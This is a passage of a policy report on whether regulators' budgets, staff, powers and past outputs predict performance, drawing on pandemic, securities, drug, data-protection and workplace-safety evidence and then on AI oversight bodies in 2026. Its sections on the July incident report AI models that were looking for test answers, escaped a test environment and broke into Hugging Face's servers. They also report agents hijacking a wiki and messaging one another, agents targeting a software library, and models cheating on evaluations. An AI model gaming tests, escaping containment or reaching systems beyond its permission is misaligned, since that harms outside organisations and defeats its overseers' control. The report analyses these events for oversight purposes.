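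| Sub-score | Kind | Correlation with mortality ratio | *p*-value after allowing for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and clinic capacity | Input | −0.41 | 0.034 |
| Epidemiology workforce | Input | −0.11 | 0.010 |
| National emergency plan | Formal | −0.23 | 0.098 |
| Cross-border health agreements | Formal | −0.30 | 0.0007 |
| Exercising response plans | Output | −0.12 | 0.082 |
| Immunisation | Output | −0.14 | 0.006 |
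| Completing outside assessments | Output | +0.17 | 0.45 |
| Government effectiveness | None of these | −0.60 | Below 0.0001 |

No kind of indicator is clearly the best. Practising a plan was no better a predictor than having one, and neither was clearly related to deaths after the researchers adjusted for income. Cross-border agreements, a formal indicator, was the only sub-score outside the risk environment category to pass the strict threshold. The agreements may have helped directly, since EU countries took in one another's patients during the pandemic, or the sub-score may partly measure EU membership.

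Rose and colleagues compared 2019 sub-scores with excess deaths in 128 countries. Each extra point for exercising plans was associated with 0.32 more deaths per 100,000 people after 100 days. Practising a plan is very unlikely to cause deaths. The sub-score had only three possible values (0, 50 and 100), and 73% of countries scored zero. Countries that hold exercises probably also count their dead better. Countries with no excess death figures averaged 22.5 for surveillance and reporting, compared with 57.9 for the rest.

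The pandemic provides weak evidence on whether tested abilities predict outcomes better than plans do. Few countries had tested their abilities, and the index recorded those tests crudely, without measuring how well the exercises went.

Government effectiveness, a general rating of how well a government makes and carries out policy, correlated more strongly than the whole index did. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relation using their own measure of it, so this result is also uncertain. Jang and colleagues found that only two of the six categories, early detection and risk environment, were significantly related to excess deaths in 2021.

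### What carries over to AI bodies

Under-reporting is also a problem for AI. A country with skilled testers will find more flaws in models, and one with a strict reporting law will record more incidents. A simple comparison would make both seem worse than a country that neither tests models nor requires reports. Exposure matters as age did for COVID-19, since a country that is home to several frontier developers will have more incidents inside its borders however well it governs those developers. Epidemiologists could get around missing diagnoses by counting deaths from all causes, but there is no equivalent total for AI harms, because a company may never learn that someone used a model to break into its network.

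The American experience also shows the risk of measuring an AI body separately from the government around it. Ledesma and colleagues attribute the country's poor result partly to states following different strategies, early rules that held up testing equipment, and confused public messages. None of these problems was a shortage of scientists or laboratories. Similarly, CAISSI could test a model well while nobody with the power to act reads the results. The closest equivalent of public trust may be trust between developers and testers, because AISI and CAISSI both depend on companies to share their models, but this is a guess.

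The same method would not work for AI, because only 11 countries have an AI institute. A correlation of −0.39 across 183 countries is very unlikely to be due to chance, but across 11 countries its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.80 to +0.27, so it could not show whether better scores went with more harm or less. A study would need about 50 countries for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that strong.

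Every country also faced roughly the same threat from COVID-19 at roughly the same time, and each country's deaths depended largely on what happened inside its borders. Rose and colleagues found that island countries had 51 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than other countries after 100 days, probably because they could control who came in. With frontier models, if AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, users in Brazil are safer too, although Brazil did nothing. A comparison of harm between countries would not show this benefit, even if AISI's work had prevented a great deal of harm.

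## Do better-resourced regulators perform better?

The pandemic index mixed resources with laws, plans and exercises, so it is a poor test of money and staff alone. Researchers who study ordinary regulators have separated resources from these other factors, and they find fairly consistently that more resources go with more or faster work. There are exceptions, such as in European data protection, where one of the better-funded authorities is among the least active. There is much less evidence that resources also bring better decisions.

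### Securities: budgets against legal powers

In 2006 the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer scored securities regulators on formal qualities, such as independence and the power to investigate. The scores had little relation to the size of a country's stock market. The World Bank adopted the conclusion that enforcement by private investors matters more to a growing market than enforcement by the state.

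Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, suspected that the index of regulators' formal powers was flawed. France's regulator scored well above average on it but had only about a third of the average budget. A second published index of regulators' powers had a correlation of −0.11 with the first, so at least one was probably a bad measure. Jackson and Roe instead measured resources by staff per million people and budget per billion dollars of GDP. Their main sample has staff figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34.

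They then put both kinds of measure into the same regression, which in simplified form is

*M* = *a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*P* + *cX* + *e*.

Here *M* is the size of a country's stock market, *R* is the regulator's resources, *P* is its score for formal powers, *X* is other influences such as national wealth and the efficiency of the courts, and *e* is everything else. *b*₁ is how much larger the market tends to be in a country with one more unit of resources and the same *P* and *X*. If legal powers mattered and resources did not, *b*₂ would be clearly above zero and *b*₁ would not.

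Jackson and Roe found that regulators' resources were more consistently associated with stock market development than formal powers were. They measured the market in four ways (total value of shares, trading volume, number of domestic firms and number of new share offerings) and tested staff and budget separately against each. Resources were statistically significant in seven of these eight regressions, and formal powers in one. In an average country, shares were worth about 80% of GDP. A budget one standard deviation higher, or about $109,000 more per billion dollars of GDP, was associated with a share value nearly twice as high. Disclosure rules that were stricter by one standard deviation were associated with an increase of less than 20%.

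A few unusual countries account for part of this. Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Singapore have very large markets and well-funded regulators. Nigeria's reported budget, relative to GDP, was four times that of the United States, and Jackson and Roe wondered whether someone had misplaced a decimal point. When they used a method that gives outliers less weight, staffing was statistically significant in only eight of 20 regressions and budget in 11. Resources also did not predict how efficient or stable the markets were.

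The main objection is that rich markets may fund large regulators. A country with many shareholders has more voters who want protection from fraud, and more companies to supervise. Jackson and Roe accept this and expect causation to run both ways. They point out that Congress cut the SEC's funding when the stock market did well in the 1990s and raised it after the Enron scandal, so budgets do not simply rise with markets. The point is fair for the United States, but it does not explain why Hong Kong has both a large market and a large regulator.

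They also tried to isolate the effect with an instrument, a variable that affects the market only through the regulator's resources. Using English-style common law as the instrument gave no significant results. Using the size of the economy gave significant results in six of eight cases, but it was a statistically weak instrument, and a large economy may need a large stock market regardless of the regulator's resources.

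In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Jackson and fellow law professor Jeffery Zhang concede that comparisons across countries are poorly suited to showing causes. They argue that later research, including work on the SEC's enforcement actions and how it allocates resources, has established that enforcement affects markets. That research makes the direction of the effect more believable, but it does not confirm that a bigger budget could double the size of a market.

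An indicator can forecast an outcome well without causing it, but the study does not quite test forecasting. Its resource figures come mainly from a directory published in 2006, while its market figures are for 2004 or earlier. The study therefore shows that well-funded regulators and large markets tend to occur together, but not whether a regulator's budget predicts the size of the market several years later.

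Jackson and Roe considered measuring enforcement actions instead of resources. They decided against it because many countries had no data, some regulators work through informal warnings, and a strong regulator can deter violations and so take few actions. The American and British regulators had similar resources, but the American one imposed far more public sanctions, so counting sanctions would have made the British one look weak.

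### Medicines: more staff, faster reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review the evidence for a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money the agency had for staff mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or drug companies.

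This is a more direct test than Jackson and Roe's, because the FDA's own staff produce the reviews. But the extra staff were not assigned at random, and other things changed at the same time. According to the Harvard Gazette, the 1992 law also required the agency to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts. That deadline may explain some of the speedup attributed to staff. The estimate also can't hold for large staff increases, since at that rate 364 more people would reduce a 12-month review to zero.

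The effect on the quality of decisions is less clear. The Harvard Gazette reports that Carpenter and colleagues later found that the FDA approves many drugs just before the deadline. Carpenter thought this might have unintended consequences for safety, and that steady growth in resources might serve patients better than deadlines do. The Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003) noted that Congress's auditors and the FDA disagreed about whether the agency had withdrawn more drugs from sale since the fees began.

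A later study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that the evidence behind approvals had become weaker, as Advisory Board (2020) reported. AJMC's *Faster Drug Approvals, Weaker Data* says that 80.6% of approvals in 1995–1997 were supported by at least two pivotal trials, the main trials meant to show that a drug works, compared with 52.8% in 2015–2017. The FDA also accepted more surrogate measures, such as a change in a blood test instead of longer survival. These changes probably resulted more from the special approval programmes Congress created than from the number of reviewers. One such programme may even have avoided the trade-off between speed and safety. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) found that the FDA's "breakthrough" designation cut clinical development times by 23% without making the drugs less safe.

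The FDA's review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, but the time from the first human trial to approval stayed at about eight years. Americans get many new drugs before people in other countries do, but Brown University School of Public Health (2026) attributes this less to fast reviews than to when companies apply and which drugs they submit. The FDA's staffing therefore predicts review times well, but it is a weaker predictor of when patients get a drug and has not been shown to predict whether the agency was right to approve it.

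### Data protection: similar staff, very different results

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. National authorities enforce it, and each takes the lead on companies whose main European base is in its country. They all apply the same law, so Europe should be a good place to see how resources affect regulators' performance.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, collected data on their staff numbers and "corrective" decisions (those that issue a warning, reprimand, order or fine). The table uses figures from EDPB (2023) for ten of the larger authorities in 2022, the last full year that source covers. The final column is calculated from the other two.

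| Country | Staff | Corrective decisions | Decisions per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 218 | 774 | 3.55 |
| Bulgaria | 75 | 258 | 3.44 |
| Germany | 1,046 | 3,261 | 3.12 |
| Italy | 148 | 222 | 1.50 |
| Hungary | 123 | 170 | 1.38 |
| France | 270 | 178 | 0.66 |
| Sweden | 105 | 67 | 0.64 |
| Poland | 259 | 36 | 0.14 |
| Netherlands | 174 | 17 | 0.10 |
| Czechia | 107 | 8 | 0.07 |

The correlation between staff and decisions is 0.96 across all ten countries, but this is almost entirely due to Germany. The correlation falls to 0.19 without Germany, and to −0.19 without Germany and Spain. Among authorities with 75 to 270 staff, staff numbers therefore barely predict how many decisions they take.

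Some of the variation comes from differences in what the authorities do and what they count. Czechia assigns 17% of its staff to work unrelated to data protection, and a reprimand to a shopkeeper counts the same as an order to a multinational. But these differences cannot plausibly explain why Spain, with only a quarter more staff than the Netherlands, took 45 times as many decisions.

Changes in a regulator's resources over time don't reliably predict its output either. noyb, a campaign group that brings many GDPR complaints, notes in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. In 2025 the authority imposed four fines totalling €1.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

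The same report shows that the totals for fines are a poor indicator of resources. Slovakia imposed the most fines, 542, but they averaged only €865. Ireland imposed four, which made up 46% of the €1.16 billion in fines across all the authorities, almost entirely because of a single €530 million fine against TikTok. The value of fines depends mostly on where the largest companies have their European headquarters.

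### Ireland's regulator and its critics

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU data privacy regulator for Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok. In 2020, the European Commission warned that the Irish authority might need more resources than the country's population would suggest, according to Insurance Journal's *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). The authority had 145 staff that year and has since doubled in size. The figures below come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), except the 2024 figures for staff and fines, which come from Euronews (2025), and for large inquiries, which come from Mondaq's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2024*.

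| Ireland | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at end of year | 251 | 295 | +18% |
| New cases received | 11,091 | 16,160 | +45% |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 | +12% |
| Cross-border complaints concluded | 145 | 208 | +43% |
| Large inquiries concluded | 4 | 4 | None |
| Fines imposed | €652 million | €531 million | −19% |

For everyday cases, output grew roughly in line with staff. The authority concluded about 42 cases per employee in 2024 and 40 in 2025. It still fell behind because new cases grew faster than both staff and output, and cases concluded fell from 95% of cases received to 73%. The commissioners say that many complainants now use AI, which makes the paperwork longer and more complicated. Headcount alone would have predicted the number of cases concluded quite well, but not the growing backlog.

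The number of large inquiries did not increase, and most of the criticism is about them. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a critical report on enforcement, found that the other European authorities had overruled 75% of Ireland's investigation decisions in EU-wide cases because they wanted tougher action. noyb calculates that only 0.26% of Irish cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. It also says that its two biggest cases against Meta, which led to fines of almost €1.6 billion, had to go to the EDPB first.

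The Irish authority calls this an "unfair" narrative. *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (The Irish Times, 2025) describes papers in which the authority pointed to more than €4 billion in fines since the GDPR began. It also compared its roughly 280 staff and €29.4 million with the 270 people and €55 million that the European Commission had for a single law, the Digital Services Act. It asked for about €10 million more for 2026, and the government promised €3 million.

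Both sides have a case. Ireland handles ordinary complaints among the quickest in Europe, with a median of three months from receipt to closure, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Its low rate of fines is weak evidence against it, since Slovakia has the highest rate in Europe but its fines are tiny. The overruled decisions are stronger evidence. The Commission found that the EDPB had told the lead authority to change its draft in all nine disputes it had settled, so being overruled at that stage was normal, but Ireland's drafts reached that stage far more often than any other authority's. A shortage of staff can explain why an inquiry takes years, but it is a poor explanation for why other regulators thought the drafts too lenient. The EDPB had no such disputes to settle in 2025, which it takes as a sign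 that the authorities now agree more.

Money may not have been the main constraint on Ireland's regulator either. Its funding rose by only about €1 million, or 4%, in 2025, while its staff grew by 18%. It had underspent in earlier years, and it told the government that it could have hired more people in 2025 if another department had not ordered a pause in recruitment. Forecasts for a regulator in a given year can therefore differ considerably depending on whether they are based on its budget or its headcount.

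### Workplace safety: what an inspection causes

None of these studies shows whether the funded work is effective. To find out, researchers need to compare companies that a regulator inspects with similar companies that it does not. Ordinary inspection records are misleading because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries there would probably fall the next year even without an inspection, since the bad year was partly bad luck.

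California avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

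This is the best causal evidence in any of the four fields, but it covers only the average effect of an inspection in one state's more hazardous industries. It does not show that an agency with twice the budget would carry out twice as many inspections, or that the extra inspections would work as well. It also leaves out improvements that firms made because they feared an inspection.

The result helps explain why comparisons between whole countries can find no relationship between a regulator's resources and its performance. Suppose a state has 100,000 workplaces with equal injury rates, and a larger budget pays for another 1,000 inspections. If each inspection cuts injuries at the inspected workplace by 9.4%, the state's total falls by 0.094%, which is too little to notice in the annual statistics. A regulator's budget can therefore correlate only weakly with national outcomes even if each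 piece of its work does a lot of good.

### When resources are a good guide

Resources predicted performance best where the work was routine. An application for a new drug or an ordinary complaint takes a fairly predictable number of hours, so a larger staff can complete more of them. An inquiry into a company like TikTok depends on legal strategy, other countries' regulators and how hard the company fights. Ireland's regulator added 44 people in a year and finished the same number of inquiries as the year before.

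Clear authority matters too. The FDA's reviewers never have to persuade a company to submit its evidence, because the company can't sell the drug without their approval. But in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a review of 409 laws and policies on online misinformation, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) argue that legal authority alone is a poor guide. Governments adopted 11 such measures in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra conclude that the measures' effectiveness depends on institutions' capacity to enforce them as well as on the powers they grant. They base this conclusion on a handful of cases, including Singapore's law on online falsehoods, and list systematic records of enforcement among the work still to do. Their conclusion agrees with what Jackson and Roe found for securities.

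Jackson and Roe's regression adds resources (*R*) and powers (*P*), so a large enough budget can make up for having no powers at all. This is a mistake if a regulator needs both. Multiplying *R* by *P* would be more accurate for a regulator that cannot act without legal authority, because the product is zero when either is zero.

Funding predicts performance best when a regulator is severely short of money. For example, after its 2026 budget was cut again, Austria's data protection authority said it could not replace most of its roughly 20 administrative interns and would comment on draft laws only in exceptional cases, according to epicenter.works' *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*. Its fines had barely changed, from 62 in 2024 to 58 in 2025, so a count of fines would have given little warning of these problems. A regulator that can choose its cases may cope better with a tight budget.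 *The road not taken*, a study of the SEC, found that limited resources did not critically undermine the agency's ability to detect the more serious cases of misreporting.

Most regulators say they are short of money, so their claims do little to show which ones are. The vast majority of data protection authorities told the EDPB that they lacked resources, including several whose budgets had grown by more than half since 2020. Unspent money and a growing backlog, both of which Ireland's regulator has had, are better indicators. Unspent money suggests that something other than the budget is holding the regulator back, and a growing backlog suggests that demand has outgrown its staff.

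Running an existing set of tests on a new model is the closest that AI bodies' work comes to reviewing a drug application. CAISSI is clearly short of money for this testing, so a larger budget should lead to more tests, as long as developers keep sharing their models. The AI Office's first contested case against a large developer will probably be more like an Irish inquiry, and the Office's headcount will be a poor predictor of how long the case takes or who wins.

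## How did the AI bodies perform when events tested them in 2026?

The AI bodies faced two direct tests in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the same spring OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both models were much better at hacking than earlier ones, and governments had to work out quickly how dangerous they were. In July, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and governments had to respond to the accident.

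### The spring releases

The American government had more than a year's warning that AI was approaching this level of hacking ability, but IFP judged it "largely unprepared". In the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

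IFP wrote this while arguing for a larger CAISSI. A larger CAISSI might have told officials sooner what the models could do, but it would not necessarily have given the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, because that access depended on the developer and on arrangements between agencies.

| 2026 | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Receives Mythos Preview for testing when Anthropic announces it | Loses a new director within days | Has no access to Mythos |
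| May | Finds that both models solve nearly all its longest narrow cyber tasks | Signs testing agreements with three more developers | Hears from five MEPs that its resources don't match its tasks |
| June–July | Publishes new estimates that allow models 20 times as many tokens | Reportedly receives an order to stop publishing on leading models, then assesses two Chinese ones | Is still struggling to get Mythos |

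AISI did best. It had access to Mythos from the start, and within weeks its tests showed how far AI hacking had advanced and that the test suite had become too easy.

CAISI is harder to judge because it published nothing about either model. It probably tested both, since it already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its work seems to have had little influence on the strongest American response, the export controls of 12 June.

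The AI Office could only ask for access, since its enforcement powers did not start until August. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández. The EU's problem was roughly the reverse of America's, because its cyber defenders had been offered access to Mythos but its AI regulator had not.

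Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Office had its enforcement powers, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office was still having trouble getting access in late July. By then, the Commission had promised a blueprint for "structured access" to frontier models.

The blueprint was to be part of the action plan on cybersecurity and AI that the European Commission (2026) presented on 7 July. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that testing models before release was key to reducing risk and that the EU aimed to have more evaluation capacity working by 2027. That will be too late for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had already reached Mythos 5.1 by September 2026.

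### The July incident

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). Faegre Drinker, a law firm, dates OpenAI's own disclosure to 21 July. OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. They had been taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for the answers.

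ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, says that the first agent got out between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI reportedly didn't know until Hugging Face published its post. If so, OpenAI could not have told any government sooner.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) says that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet.

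| 2026 | At the companies | At the AI bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's first agent leaves the test environment | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | |
| 17 July | | CAISSI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts its hacking tests | AISI and CAISSI publish their assessment of Kimi K3, also Chinese |
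| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the three organisations | |
| 2 August | | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | | The AI Office sends its first information requests |

Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog". This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also notified the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That notice would not necessarily have reached a member of parliament. Benifei's broader point still holds, because officials knew only what the companies chose to tell them, whether in a blog post or a report.

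AISI had examined GPT-5.6 before the July accident and found several vulnerabilities. But the accident began during an internal OpenAI test of models whose safeguards the company had deliberately lowered. AISI's most relevant finding, reported the same month, was that models sometimes cheat in its tests.

More testing of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem. There were three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. AISI's cyber suite takes 355 runs per model, so at that rate, testing a model would have had less than a 1% chance of producing an incident. The comparison is rough because the escapes depended on the companies' test setups as well as on the models.

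Neither AISI nor CAISSI appears to have published an account of the incident. Bastians and Herbosch instead point readers to OpenAI and to METR, an independent evaluation group, which published an investigation on 26 August. In Washington, Jay Obernolte, who had sponsored the bill to fund CAISSI, said the hack showed the centre needed adequate resources. Whitford (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* that a White House official agreed the centre could "certainly benefit" from more resources but said hiring was difficult.

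Two further OpenAI incidents, both found by independent researchers, came to light in September. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. Hugging Face had found its own break-in and Anthropic its own three incidents, so as far as is publicly known, no government body discovered any of the year's best-known incidents.

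### The EU's first enforcement effort

Providers of the most advanced models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. In the first year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice" even after 2 August 2026, with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

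By early August the Office had also opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It had appointed an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time. The whistleblower channel could matter a good deal, because the Office's own staff found none of these incidents.

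Critics thought the Office had been slow to react. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a trade group that called Europe's response to the July break-in "silence". She also quotes Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

The first requests went out on 24 August, 22 days after the powers took effect. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mätzler adds that providers of the most powerful models got extra questions. The requests look more like a general survey of the industry than an investigation of what happened in July.

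In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki. Regnier told journalists that such reports were "not just a tick-box", but he wouldn't say when this one had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the date matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. It sets no obvious deadline for reporting an agent that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

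Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation is better evidence, and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also carried it. Euractiv's main finding was about the RubyGems incident. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

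On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen had told the expert panel on 9 October that the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

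Virkkunen named no companies, and her description would also fit the August survey. But the two companies probably received a second round of requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates requests about the breaches to October and says they included a question about whether any EU-based organisation had been hit.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

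The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its duties to secure the most powerful models and report serious incidents apply to providers whose models are already on the market. OpenAI's test in July was internal, but one of the two models involved was already on sale.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the test was internal and the model unreleased. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, in effect replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was a product available in Europe and that OpenAI owed the usual duties for it. The incident involved two models, and each is describing a different one. OpenAI says the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, which helps its case, but Sol was still involved. Anthropic's incidents involved a similar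 mix, with two named models and an internal one.

Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI had to report the July incident, but that the rules may not cover future ones. A company could avoid the argument about Sol by testing only unreleased models. Commission officials therefore seem to prefer a broader argument, which Faisal calls effect-based. They think the testing exemption no longer protects a company once an agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU, regardless of which model escaped.

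The argument about Sol seems safer in court because it needs no new reading of the exemption. The effect-based argument would be more useful if a court accepted it, since companies do their most demanding tests before release. Küsters notes that aviation solved a similar problem by having independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. MLex (2026) reported that by September, lawmakers and lawyers were discussing whether the EU should change the law to cover models in testing.

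The Commission has not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing them against both companies and could start in December or January. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Stanciuc reports that the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

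By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Office had only asked for information. That is slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks, but not for a European regulator, given how long Ireland's large data protection inquiries have taken.

### CAISSI's directors and its line to the White House

CAISI lacked stable leadership during both events. ABC News reports that the director who started in April was fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

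Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre has an informal reporting line to the White House. Critics fear that its findings will be muted and that decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons will be politicised. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants such institutions to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Optimists expect the move to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

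CAISI had already stopped publishing assessments in July, before its reporting line changed, so the change probably wasn't the cause. But the earlier order to stop publishing on leading models reportedly also came from the administration, which suggests that what the critics describe had begun before the change.

The optimists' case will depend on what work the White House gives the centre. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The move would look much better if the administration gave CAISSI that job, the money to do it and permission to publish the results.

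### What each measure would have predicted

To compare the measures, we need to define good performance. For the spring releases, we define it as getting Mythos quickly and publishing useful results. Of the three bodies, only AISI did this. For the July incident, we define it as formally requiring the developers to explain themselves. Only the AI Office did this, although it has yet to finish.

| Measure | What it would have predicted | Spring releases | July incident |
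|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | AISI strongest, CAISSI weakest | Right about AISI | Wrong about who would act |
| Headcount | AISI strongest, the AI Office short of enforcers | Right about AISI | Wrong about who would act, perhaps right that it would be slow |
| Past outputs | AISI strongest, the AI Office weakest | Right about AISI | Wrong |
| Formal powers | The AI Office strongest, but only from August | Right that it couldn't demand access, no help on who would receive it | Right |

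People made some of these predictions in advance. On 18 May, five MEPs, including Benifei, warned the Commission that the AI Office's "resourcing trajectory" did not match the scale and complexity of its work. Their warning is plausible, because a few dozen people are now handling answers from more than 30 companies and preparing two investigations. The Commission has itself proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

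Some of the correct entries are less impressive than they look. CAISI's small budget suggested that it would publish little, and it did. But the administration reportedly ordered it to stop publishing, and a richer centre would have had to obey the same order. CAISI's past outputs predicted its silence in the spring rather well, but only for readers who checked the subjects of its reports, because its only published tests of American models dated from 2024.

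The formal measure also depends on what an index records. An index based only on whether a jurisdiction had an AI law would have ranked the EU first in April, when the AI Office couldn't get the model. One that recorded the power to fine would have changed on 2 August, but it would not have shown that lawyers disagree about whether that power covers models being tested.

Comparing three bodies with different jobs is not enough to show whether inputs or outputs predict performance better. AISI leads on budget, headcount and published tests, so its success in the spring supports all three measures equally. In July it could not have formally questioned OpenAI, however large its budget. The pattern in the table could also be due to chance. A measure that ranked the three bodies at random would be right about the best performer a third of the time. With four such measures, there is about an 80%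 chance (1 − (2/3)⁴) that at least one would be right about a given event.

Changes within each body over the year are a little more informative, because its job stayed the same. The AI Office had much the same staff in July and August, but in July it was still asking for access to Mythos, and three weeks after its powers took effect it was sending formal requests to companies on three continents. CAISSI stopped publishing midway through a fiscal year, although its budget had not been cut. AISI kept all its money and staff but lost access to new American models for 17 days in September because of a White House request.

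In all three cases, the change came from law or politics. This doesn't show that resources are unimportant, because budgets change about once a year and were unlikely to explain changes that happened within weeks. The July break-in had also put the AI Office under pressure to use its new powers.

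## Do forecasts and scenarios favour inputs, and why?

The main published scenarios and indexes contain hardly any input indicators, such as budgets, staff and computing power, even though these are easy to count. Most of their governance variables are formal, recording that a law, plan or body exists. Forecasts that did rely on money or headcount would be a concern, since neither showed which AI body would act in July 2026.

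### What the variables measure

Four recent works give enough detail to check whether they favour inputs. Two are sets of scenarios, meaning stories about how AI could develop. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a planning tool for British officials, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote its scenarios for policymakers in general. The other two are methods for assessing countries as they are now. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates the readiness of 24 countries using 130 yes-or-no questions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes 25 criteria for scoring a country's AI policies.

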